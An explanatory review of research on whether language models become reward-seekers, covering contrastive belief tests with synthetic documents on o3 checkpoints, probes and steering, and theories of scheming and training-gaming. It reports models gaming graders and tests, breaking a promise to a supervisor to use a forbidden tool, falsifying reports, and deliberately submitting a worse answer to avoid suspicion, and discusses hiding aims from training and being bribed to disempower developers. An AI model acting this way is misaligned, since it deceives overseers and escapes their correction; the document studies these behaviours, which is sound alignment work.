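Højmark and colleagues suspect that metagaming distorts the measurements. In one sample, the prompt said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The late checkpoint noted that double quotes would earn the better score. It then wondered whether it was really being tested on siding with OpenAI even if that lowered its grade, and submitted single quotes. The model acted against the stated grader, but perhaps only to satisfy another grader it had inferred. Such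 clear cases were rare in the o3 checkpoints, and more often the reasoning was so long and changed direction so many times that nobody could connect it to the final action.

This suspicion is plausible but hard to test with the same data, because the measures would look flat whether reward-seeking had grown but metagaming hid it, or it hadn't grown at all. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that these measures provide little evidence either way. They favour the view that reward-seeking grew, mainly because of their contrastive belief test, which doesn't rely on what the model writes.

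Another approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic has done this for some Claude models and described the results in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would check, and tailored their output to it. Anthropic also used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. So a count based only on written reasoning would miss some cases. But the monitor detects a pattern associated with graders, which could be present without affecting what the model does.

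Anthropic studied Claude Fable 5 with linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a property off a model's internal activity. It found that the model represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were hard to exploit. This difference grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic then steered the model, altering its internal activity as it ran, to weaken its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

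Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe because researchers change the representation and observe what follows. If the representation of the grader had not influenced the model's behavior, weakening it should have made little difference to the reward. But changing a model's internal activity can also damage its performance in general, so the fall in reward is most informative when compared with the effect of an equally large but unrelated change.

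The habit account can also explain why a representation affects behaviour. Training could teach a model to recognise an environment that is easy to exploit and to respond with a fixed set of tricks. The representation would then work as a cue, much like the visible test file in the Roman-numeral task, and weakening it would reduce the reward by making the tricks less frequent. This version of the habit account would be harder to defend if a model changed its behaviour to suit whatever it came to believe the grader scores highly, including things that training never rewarded.

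A case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, shows how flexible this kind of reasoning can be. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, but it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A fixed habit of submitting stolen answers or a simple drive for the highest score would have led it to submit the perfect solution.

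## Does behaviour change when a model's beliefs about the grader change?

Højmark and colleagues gave a model new beliefs about what its grader rewards, kept the tasks the same, and checked whether its behaviour changed. They used this test because a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acts.

A reward-seeker should follow the new beliefs, even towards behaviour that training never rewarded, while a reinforced heuristic should carry on as before.

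### Why the prompt is a poor place for the belief

The simplest way to give a model a belief is to state it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this on short Python tasks by adding a note that the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They then swapped the two preferences and compared the results. Both o3 checkpoints moved towards whichever style the grader preferred, wherever the note appeared.

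But the size of the shift depended heavily on the note's wording and position. When the note appeared in the system or developer part of the prompt, which OpenAI's models give more weight than the user's message, the early checkpoint shifted more than the late one. When it appeared in the user's message, the late checkpoint shifted more if the grader disagreed with users (69 percentage points against 56), and both shifted about equally if the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5, a later model, favoured the grader by 19 points over users and by 40 points over OpenAI's leadership. After the researchers added a one-line prefix hinting at a hidden purpose, those figures fell to −9 and −5.

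The researchers think the most likely cause is metagaming, because an open conflict between a grader and a company's leadership looks like a test. The late checkpoint also follows instructions less reliably in general, which would reduce its shift in behaviour whatever its motives.

They also distrust the method because it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking that they expected over training. This reason is weaker, because if they prefer another method partly for showing that increase, its results are not fully independent evidence that the increase happened. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason for distrust, since one line of text should not change whose approval a model pursues.

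### Teaching a belief with invented documents

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict the text of invented documents written as though some claim were true. They first described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style. A language model then extracted individual facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents totalled about 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and the model under study trained on them once.

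The beliefs concerned three choices of style in Python. One is whether to build a list with a comprehension or a for-loop:

```python
# list comprehension
short = [name for name in names if len(name) < 5]

# for-loop
short = []
for name in names:
    if len(name) < 5:
        short.append(name)
```

The other two are whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors and continue or stop immediately. A model has little reason of its own to favour either option in any of these choices. In one invented document, a script for a training video, solutions that consistently use comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. In another, a record of an OpenAI staff meeting, using double quotation marks is described as a matter of company values.

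The researchers checked that the documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave. If the documents had described AI behaviour, a model could simply have imitated it, whether or not the model was interested in reward.

In early versions of the training, the models could state the new fact when asked directly, but often failed to use it while writing code. The standard recipe puts a tag at the start of each document and mixes in ordinary text, so that models don't bring up the invented facts where they are irrelevant. Højmark and colleagues removed both. This made the models more likely to bring up the beliefs during a task, though in some settings they still seldom did.

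### Why one changed belief can mislead

If a model writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it could be trying to please the grader. It could also have concluded that comprehensions are good style, that users want them too, and that writing them is helpful. Højmark and colleagues call this second explanation belief transfer.

In one early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was then taught that a fictional EU regulation required code to use comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want its code to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Across these early experiments, models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so it was unclear from the results whom a model was trying to please.

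The solution was to teach each copy that the grader and users prefer opposite styles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. Both copies read equal amounts of text in favour of each style, so any difference between them should come from who prefers which. Other versions replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law, which served as a control because it would not normally play a part in a model's training.

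Take one feature, such as comprehensions. Let $p_1$ be the share of outputs with that feature from the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers its opposite, and let $p_2$ be the share from the copy with the reverse beliefs. The simplest measure is

$$p_1-p_2.$$

A model that always writes comprehensions out of habit has a gap of zero, because both of its copies write them equally often. The gap is positive if behaviour follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority.

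Differences between percentages are hard to compare when some features are already very common or very rare. A feature that appears in 95% of outputs can rise by only 5 points. The researchers therefore mainly use the log-odds gap,

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Each fraction is the odds of the feature in one copy, so a given log-odds gap always means the odds differ by the same factor. A rise from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.5, while a rise from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make the logarithm infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. A feature that never appears in 300 outputs then has an estimated rate of 1/302.

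### A promise to a supervisor

The clearest result concerns honesty. The documents for this experiment described tasks that a rule prevents an AI from completing. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a coding task that requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise. They ran the experiment on an early and a late checkpoint from the part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, which came before any safety training.

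| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 4.2 |

The log-odds gap for the late checkpoint is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\ln\frac{0.09}{0.91}\approx1.90+2.31=4.21,$$

and for the early one

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.24}{0.76}\approx-0.405+1.153\approx0.75.$$

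Swapping the beliefs multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so chance would move the late gap by roughly half a unit of log-odds either way and the early gap by somewhat less, which is too little to explain the difference between them.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty reduced the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since every copy learned that somebody important wanted it. If so, the early checkpoint responded to a demand for honesty from either party, while the late one responded mainly when the demand came from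 the grader.

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail it. It promised not to use the tool, then used it anyway. A fixed habit of finishing tasks could explain the broken promise, but not why the same checkpoint usually kept its promise when the documents gave the grader a different preference.

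The promise task closely resembles the situations in the documents, which probably made the new beliefs easy to apply. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested the same copies on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and much larger at the late one. So the effect isn't limited to promises about tools, though both tasks involve the same trade-off between honesty and success.

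### Quotation marks and for-loops

The coding-style experiment was much larger. Four authorities make six pairs, and each pair was combined with three styles and two directions, so every checkpoint needed 36 separately finetuned copies. The researchers did this for four o3 checkpoints and tested the copies on 14 sets of tasks. Four sets were coding tests, and the other ten put a small programming task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor or falsify a compliance report, but here the researchers scored only the style of the code.

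Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed the grader. The separate sets of tasks were less consistent. For the four coding tests and the average, Højmark and colleagues estimate these probabilities that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint:

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
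|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promise task | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A value near 0.5 means the data don't show which way the gap moved, and 0.171 means it probably shrank. On the ten added sets, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had values above 0.95. The researchers don't know why the increase is weaker on some tasks. The models may think less about graders during those tasks, or recall the documents less often.

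The comparisons without the grader are an important control. If later checkpoints were just better at acting on whatever they had read, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have grown too, but they changed comparatively little. The probability of an increase was 0.980 for users against EU law, which is strong evidence of some increase but doesn't measure its size.

These probabilities account for chance variation between outputs but not between training runs, because each setting had only one finetuned copy. To estimate the variation between runs, the researchers trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, five times on one setting and found final rates between 82% and 86%. That range is about 0.3 in log-odds, which is small compared with the late checkpoint's gap of 4.2 in the promise task but could matter where the evidence is already mixed. The true variation may be larger, because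 the five runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents and used an earlier version of the training recipe.

### Testing the test on known aims

A large gap means little unless the method can identify whom a model is trying to please when the answer is already known. To test this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they told the original model to serve one of these authorities in workplace scenarios where all three wanted different things, and kept the attempts where it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared as its own aim, and trained the new version on the rewritten attempts.

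On short Python tasks, the test identified all three versions correctly. The grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite style. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions also gave the expected result on the three other coding tests, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

The researchers attribute this failure to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to put company policy above user requests. More varied training data had also reduced the problem during development. Training the model to please users still moved the gap towards users on every test.

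They add that this version had learned its aim least well, but their own checks only partly support this. When asked directly whom it tried to please, it chose users 82% of the time, while the other two versions chose their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. But when it had to act in a conflict between the three authorities, it sided with users in 72% of cases, slightly more often than the other versions sided with theirs (67% and 70%). With only 54 cases for each version, the differences in this second test could easily be chance, but they don't suggest a weaker aim.

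So a positive gap alone doesn't prove that a model is mainly trying to please its grader. Comparing the gap in two versions of the same model gives better evidence, because a bias in the documents should affect both. The o3 results are comparisons of this kind.

A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. On comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b after this training, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This difference between the two models matches Redwood's own impression of them. The gaps on the other coding tests were also generally larger after the training, except for Kimi on the promise task, where it almost never used one of the three styles, so the estimates were very uncertain.

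This result would be strange if the models had learned only a collection of exploits. None of the documents mentioned those exploits, and the choice between a comprehension and a for-loop had nothing to do with editing a test file. The result is less useful as a check on the method, because nobody had established by other means how strongly these models pursued reward.

The same gpt-oss-120b model also behaved in a way that looks very much like habit. When the researchers asked it a simple question about the documents it had read, it often tried to search a code repository or the web, although it had access to neither in the chat. This spoiled 23 of 96 answers in one experiment. The researchers interpreted these attempts as a search for information about the grader. But a reinforced heuristic would make the model keep searching even where there is nothing to find, so both explanations may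 be true of this model in different situations.

### Remembering the grader and forgetting everyone else

The test assumes that each copy holds both of its beliefs while it works. The o3 checkpoints could recall both when asked, but in their reasoning on the coding tests they mentioned almost nothing except the grader's preferences, and hardly ever what users or the leadership wanted or what EU law required.

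This weakens the coding-style result. If a model remembers only that the grader likes single quotation marks, it may never notice a conflict. It could use them because they seem to be good style and assume that users will like them too. The two-belief design was meant to rule out this transfer of belief from grader to users. But unwritten beliefs can also affect behaviour, so a model that doesn't mention the users' preference hasn't necessarily forgotten it. The objection applies less to the honesty experiment, because in at least one transcript the late checkpoint recalls both preferences and chooses the grader's.

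Selective memory is arguably also part of what the test measures. The documents gave both authorities equal space, and a model that cares about graders might well think of graders first. Højmark and colleagues found that each of their three specially trained models recalled its own authority's preference better than anyone else's. In the most extreme case, the model that pleased the leadership correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time. After training on the EU documents alone, it reported that preference correctly every time, so the documents could teach the fact, and the conflict with the leadership's preference had interfered.

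Late checkpoints also mention the invented facts more often than early ones. On the ten added sets of tasks, among the fifth of outputs with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the early checkpoint's outputs mentioned them, compared with about 11% of the late one's. The larger gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a stronger motivation to please the grader. The researchers repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly and made no mistakes about any other. The average gap still increased, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing that included the grader. But on each of the added sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, and only seven or eight of the 14 sets had any usable outputs from both checkpoints. The result suggests that better recall doesn't fully explain the larger gap, but it rests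 on very little data from early in training.

The evidence against several simpler explanations is clearer. The increase remains when the researchers compare outputs whose reasoning is similar in length, use percentages instead of log-odds, or include the garbled outputs they normally discard.

The researchers could not rule out that graders are just closer in meaning to programming than users or executives are. If so, a model might associate code with graders more strongly as it becomes a better programmer. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they had not run the experiment. They argue instead that the increase also appears in the ten added sets, which are not ordinary programming tasks. This only partly answers the objection, because the behaviour measured there was still Python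 code style. The report-falsification result is better evidence against the objection, since it concerns dishonesty rather than style.

### How deep do the beliefs go?

The test also depends on the models taking the invented documents seriously. Højmark and colleagues used other language models to search about 80,000 outputs for signs that a model suspected someone had planted the information to test it. They read the highest-scoring outputs and found one clear case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down.

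They also asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no clear difference between documents about the grader and documents about the others. So there is no sign that late checkpoints had become selectively sceptical of documents about users' and executives' preferences on quotation marks. But how realistic a model rates a document may not reflect how deeply it absorbs that document in training.

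Another use of the technique gives some reason for caution. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model still misbehaved more broadly after learning to exploit tests, which might not have happened if it had fully absorbed what the documents said.

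This doesn't refute the o3 result. *Shallow Beliefs* kept the document tag and the mixture of ordinary text, both of which Højmark and colleagues had removed to make beliefs more active. It also tested the harder question of whether a belief changes what a model learns from later training. If the beliefs in the o3 experiment were shallow, they should have had little effect on behaviour, but the late checkpoint's rate of broken promises differed by 78 points. Shallow beliefs are a bigger problem when the test finds little or no gap. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't pursue reward or that the documents need more work.

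Training on documents can also change more than a belief. After this training, Redwood's gpt-oss-120b still passed an impossible test more often than the original model (39% against 16%), usually by writing a special case into its program. But it edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, the same as the original, even though Redwood's training had taught it to edit such files. The documents may have weakened that habit. The researchers did not compare their models before and after the documents on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they could have missed other side effects.

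### What readers have questioned

A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post asked whether the method works only because developers don't yet train models against it. One of the researchers replied that he somewhat expects fake documents to stop working on more capable models, which may detect that the new facts don't fit with the rest of their knowledge. He also thought developers could probably train current models to be highly sensitive to false facts.

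Another reader pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and expected such training to make models give more weight to the leadership's wishes. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b had received safety training and still showed an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour. But without results from the same model before that training, we can't tell whether the training reduced the gap.

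The same reader noted that the study doesn't look inside the models, and pointed to further details of Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, weakening the representation of the grader had mostly superficial effects, such as reducing habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and didn't markedly increase misaligned behaviour. The representation was also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

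Anthropic's result supports the claim that beliefs about graders influence what models do, using a different method on another company's models. It also suggests that the effects may often be minor. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because suppressing the idea of a grader makes a model think about graders less, while the contrastive test makes it believe that the grader wants something else. A model could change only slightly in the first experiment and still break a promise in the second.

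The o3 finding comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ greatly from the long projects where pursuit of reward could do the most harm, and that a complex task may make a model less likely to recall what it learned from the documents. They also compared the grader with only three other authorities, so something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the model more than any of the four.

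The late checkpoint's behaviour in the honesty tests is still very hard to explain by habits that run without regard to reward. Both copies had the same task, tools and prompt wording, but their documents differed on who wanted honesty. Even if training had strengthened a general habit of recalling what graders like and doing it, that habit would meet the definition of reward-seeking, because it uses a belief about the grader to choose an action. This is true whether the model values the grader's approval for itself or for what it brings. The researchers have published their documents, so others can repeat the test on open models. Repeating the o3 comparison would require OpenAI's cooperation, or another developer willing to share checkpoints from its own training.

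## If a model seeks reward, is reward its final aim?

A model that breaks a promise because it believes the grader rewards finished tasks might want the grader's approval for its own sake or for something else it brings. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when approval stops being useful for anything else.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs would fake good behaviour in training, compares the two motives to those of employees at a widget company. Some employees enjoy good performance reviews for their own sake. Others want good reviews so they can get a raise and buy a nicer house. Both groups study the review process and aim for high ratings, and Carlsmith calls the equivalent behaviour in an AI training-gaming. An employee who only tries to make good widgets isn't doing this, even if their reviews are good.

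### Which reward, and for whom?

Wanting reward for its own sake can mean different things, depending on the period over which a model wants it. Carlsmith uses the term "terminal training-gaming" only for models that want reward on the current episode. He defines an episode as a period of time such that training won't penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards. A model that wanted to maximise its reward over all time would have reason to plan beyond the episode, for instance to protect a faulty test that it expects to meet again. Carlsmith counts such a model as a schemer if it games its training now to gain power later.

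The narrow aim is usually called on-episode reward, and the wider one beyond-episode reward. The scope of beyond-episode reward depends on what the model considers itself to be. The model could care about reward for every copy that runs on the same parameters, or for all models with the same name.

Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers adds aims that are close to reward but distinct from it. In its account, an action earns reward, the reward strengthens whatever produced the action, and whatever was strengthened then shapes how the deployed model behaves. A fitness-seeker wants that influence in deployment, or something just before it in this causal chain, such as reward. A schemer wants something that the influence would let it achieve. Redwood Research sees no special reason for training to produce a model that seeks reward rather than something close to it in the chain.

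One neighbour is return. Basic policy-gradient methods strengthen each action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With a single reward $R$ at the end and $\gamma=1$, every action has the return $R$, so a model that aims only for the return on its current action behaves just like one that aims for reward over the whole episode, and training can't favour either. The two aims can lead to different behaviour if developers reward individual actions separately or limit the update for each action. Redwood Research thinks the narrower aim might be safer, since a single action is hardly ever enough to seize control, but it doesn't find this very reassuring because a model with that aim could still easily coordinate its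 actions.

A model could also want developers to select and deploy it, whether or not this brings reward. High reward is normally the way to be selected, but not always. Suppose one option earns a reward of 1 every time, and another earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 1.5. But many training methods cap how far one update can change a probability. If the cap means that a reward of 3 strengthens behaviour no more than a reward of 1, training strengthens the safe option twice as much on average. A model that wanted reward would gamble, and a model that wanted influence would not. (Redwood Research notes that training might instead produce a model that still wants reward but cares little about unusually large amounts of it.)

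Finally, a model could seek reward as a means to a separate long-term goal. Carlsmith repeats a hypothetical example in which a robot earns reward for going to place A but wants to go to place B. It goes to A during training, so that updates don't change its goal, and to B once the updates stop. The goal needn't be sinister; Carlsmith also mentions an AI that seeks reward because it wants its designers to get raises.

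It's uncertain whether scoring well would protect such a goal. If eight attempts at a task all earn 1, each has an advantage of 0 and the reward doesn't change the parameters. If some attempts fail, the parameters do change, and Carlsmith thinks these changes may well affect goals as well as skills. Also, if a model would pursue reward whatever its long-term goal was, the content of that goal doesn't affect its score, so the reward does nothing to stabilize the goal, which might drift.

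### What each aim predicts

| Final aim | In training | In a test that the model recognises | In use, when nothing can reinforce or modify the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Does whatever it expects to score best | Takes any reward on offer, even if this exposes it | Unclear, because no reward exists; may act as though still in training |
| Reward for all copies | Usually the same, but may give up some reward to help other copies | Hides anything that would cost its copies reward later | May try to control how its copies earn reward |
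| Selection for deployment | Does whatever makes selection likely, usually by scoring well | Hides anything that might prevent deployment | Has most of what it wants; may protect its position |
| A separate long-term goal | Scores well to protect the goal or gain power | Behaves well if exposure would be costly | Has no more reason to please graders; pursues the goal |

These are idealised cases, and real models probably mix several aims.

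Redwood Research discusses a kind of experiment called the honest test, which could distinguish some of these aims. Developers put the model in an isolated container and truthfully offer it full control over its own parameters and training. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it. A model that wants influence in deployment should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it might reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did.

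Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran a question-answering scenario on o3 that roughly presents this choice, because a high score blocks deployment. A model that strongly wanted to be deployed should get some answers wrong on purpose. The late checkpoint rarely took misaligned actions in this scenario, which is weak evidence against that motive. The released model took them more often, and either model may have doubted that a high score would really block deployment.

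The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in for a model that wants on-episode reward. Redwood Research thinks a lot depends on whether the model conditions on being in training, meaning that it acts as if it is in training, however unlikely this seems. Suppose that reward counts ten times as much as honesty for a model that is certain it's in training. If the model becomes 99% sure that it isn't, and reduces the weight it gives reward to 1% of what it was, honesty counts ten times as much as reward. If the model conditions on being in training, reward still counts ten times as much as honesty.

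Training should favour conditioning to some extent, because a model that doesn't condition may make less effort when it wrongly thinks nobody is grading it. But this pressure could be weak if the model is never as sure in training as it would be in real use that nobody is grading it. Without conditioning, even a small secondary motive could strongly affect the model's behaviour in real use, for better or worse.

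### Does training favour a narrow or a wide notion of reward?

Text about AI systems usually treats each named model as one individual, and developers often train a consistent character into all its copies. So when a model begins to think about its reward, it may well mean the reward of everything that runs on its parameters.

Reinforcement learning works against this wider notion of reward only where acting on it lowers reward in the current episode. Suppose our model has hard-coded the Roman numerals, and a separate episode asks whether it cheated, with a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a denial. A model that seeks only on-episode reward confesses, but one that seeks reward for all its copies may deny cheating, because a confession could lead developers to repair the test. If a confession has a 1% chance of leading to a repair, and the faulty test would have earned its copies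 an extra 0.5 in each of 1,000 later episodes, the expected loss from confessing is 5, which outweighs the gain of 1. The model therefore denies cheating, and training weakens whatever led to the denial. The same pressure arises when several copies work on one program and each earns reward only for its own part, because helping another copy takes effort away from its own work.

Training on automatically checked tasks mostly keeps episodes separate, so such conflicts are probably rare now. A model could therefore keep a broad notion of reward through training without hiding it. Conflicts should become more common as developers train models to work together. A model that wanted reward for all its copies might take risks for the group, as some agents in the Hugging Face incident did, but a trained habit of teamwork would also explain that behavior.

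Where episodes do interact, training could narrow the model's aim, or teach the model to hide a wider aim, which includes reward for other copies, until acting on it is safe. Narrowing looks easier in one respect, because the model would only have to change what it counts as itself. The wider aim is also unusually hard to hide. A model that wanted to make paperclips would know that it can't make any during training, so it would have little reason to take risks. But reward for other copies is within reach during training, so a model that wants it will be tempted to act and will be penalised more often.

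On the other hand, a model that wants reward must already understand how developers grade it, which is much of what it needs to know to hide its aims. Developers also discard models that fail their inspections, which gives a model a reason to pass only if it cares about something beyond the current episode.

Similar considerations apply to schemers, models that seek reward in training to serve a long-term goal unrelated to it. A schemer needs the extra step of reasoning that it should please the grader only as long as this serves its goal. Redwood Research argues that this step never changes what the model does in training and so may fade, leaving a model that still seeks to be selected, but no longer for the sake of another goal. Carlsmith also expects the extra reasoning to make training less likely to produce schemers. But he points out that a very wide variety of long-term goals would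 give a model a reason to score well, whereas the other goals that lead to high scores are much more specific.

In 2023 Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that training a goal-directed model with somewhat better than human abilities on varied, long tasks would produce a schemer. In 2026 a researcher considering only reward-seekers gave a 55% chance that the model's final aim is on-episode reward, 20% that it is a wider aim the model doesn't protect from training, and 25% that it is a wider aim the model does protect. These are personal judgements about future models, and no experiment has yet measured any of the quantities behind them.

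Even a model that wants only reward for its current episode may respond to incentives from outside that episode. According to a separate essay from Redwood Research, it is worryingly likely that distant parties could influence reward-seekers. For example, a hostile country could promise to reward the model retroactively if it helps to disempower its developers. A model that believed the promise could behave much like a schemer while still wanting only reward for its current actions.

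### The dispute over o3

The late o3 checkpoint often followed a hint in a stray metadata field and returned an odd number when the user had asked for an even one. One commenter argued that only a model close to a pure seeker of on-episode reward would do this. A schemer, or a model that wanted to be deployed, would probably avoid disobeying the user so openly, because developers can easily train that behavior away. The released o3 follows the hint less often, and the commenter guessed that this is mostly for good reasons, rather than because safety training taught it to cheat more cleverly.

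One of the researchers who built the test replied that nobody can tell what kind of reward-seeker the model is. He disputes that it chose to expose itself to get reward. In its reasoning, the model often concludes that nobody will catch it, or that whoever wrote the prompt wanted it to use the hint. In other tests, it decided to misbehave because it thought its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough.

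He also doubts that exposure would have harmed the model's prospects. Before safety training, it had been under little pressure to look well behaved. And a schemer might correctly expect developers to deploy it anyway, since misbehaviour on this scale doesn't usually delay a release or lead to the kind of retraining that would change a model's goals. Finally, a model that first pursued reward to serve a long-term goal could come to pursue it as a rule of thumb, without thinking about the goal in each new task.

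How much we learn from seeing a model follow the hint therefore depends on how often a schemer would follow it. Suppose a seeker of on-episode reward would follow the hint 60% of the time. If a schemer would follow it only 5% of the time, seeing a model follow it once multiplies the odds against scheming by 12. If a schemer sees no harm in being exposed and would follow it 50% of the time, the same observation multiplies those odds by only 1.2.

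The reply shows that the hint can't rule out an instrumental motive, but it isn't evidence that o3 had one. The researcher himself doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't good enough at long tasks. An interest in scoring well explains the odd numbers without any further goal, so that is the better guess for this checkpoint. The commenter's claim about the released model is weaker, since that model seems to recognise the test.

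### An experiment that could separate them

The contrastive belief test can't settle the dispute, because a model with either motive will follow whatever it believes the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking. Written reasoning is also of limited help, since a model can write that it wants to satisfy the grader without explaining why.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study, says current models are more likely to seek reward as a final aim than as a means to another goal, but acknowledges that all of the results fit either reading. It proposes instead changing the model's belief about whether graders have any power over its ability to achieve its long-term goal.

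The promise task could be adapted for this with four copies of a model. Two copies would read that the grader's scores decide which version of the model developers keep. The other two would read that the grader still assigns scores and training still uses them, but that developers will delete this version after the run whatever it scores, and that no later model will learn from it. Within each pair, one copy would believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other that it rewards honesty. Each pair gives a log-odds gap, and the quantity of interest is the difference between the gaps:

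$$I=\Delta_{\text{power}}-\Delta_{\text{no power}}.$$

If the late o3 checkpoint valued reward on the episode for its own sake, both gaps should be near the 4.2 that Højmark and colleagues found, and $I$ should be near 0. If it wanted approval only for what approval brings later, the gap without power should shrink towards 0 and $I$ should approach 4. With as many runs per copy as in the original test, $I$ would vary by about 0.7 by chance, so the experiment could easily distinguish these two results but might miss a weak instrumental motive.

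The documents would have to leave the score in place, because without grading a terminal reward-seeker would also have nothing to pursue, and its behaviour could change for that reason. A large $I$ also wouldn't distinguish a model that wants to be deployed from one with a separate goal, since deletion defeats both aims. To tell these models apart, researchers would need documents in which the model stays in use but can no longer advance its separate goal, and they would have to guess what that goal is.

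A value near 0 would be harder to interpret than a large one. The model might value reward for its own sake, but it might also be following the rule of thumb described in the o3 dispute, or have failed to recall what it read about deletion. Researchers could estimate how often these other explanations produce a value near 0 by first running the experiment on models they had trained to please graders for a known reason.

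Beliefs about consequences also seem harder to teach than beliefs about quotation marks. The follow-up describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would put it through unlearning, a procedure that removes knowledge or skills, if it scored too highly on a capabilities test. The researchers wanted to know whether it would deliberately do badly to avoid this. It sometimes did badly on purpose, but its reasoning showed that it believed the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer smart enough to do well.

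## What happens when a flawed reward is corrected?

Developers can correct the mistyped test in the Roman-numeral grader in seconds, but this doesn't change the model that learned from it. They then have three options. They can tell the model that the grader has changed, either in the prompt or through training documents. They can retrain it, using the corrected grader's scores on new attempts to update its parameters. Or they can deploy it where nobody grades its work, hoping it will no longer have a reason to exploit tests.

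### What each account predicts

Telling the model that the reward has been corrected changes only its information. A reward-seeker that believes this should stop hard-coding, while a reinforced heuristic should continue as long as its cues are present. An instrumental reward-seeker should stop only if it still thinks its scores affect something it cares about. If nobody tells the model and it can't inspect the grader, nothing should change until retraining begins under any of the three accounts.

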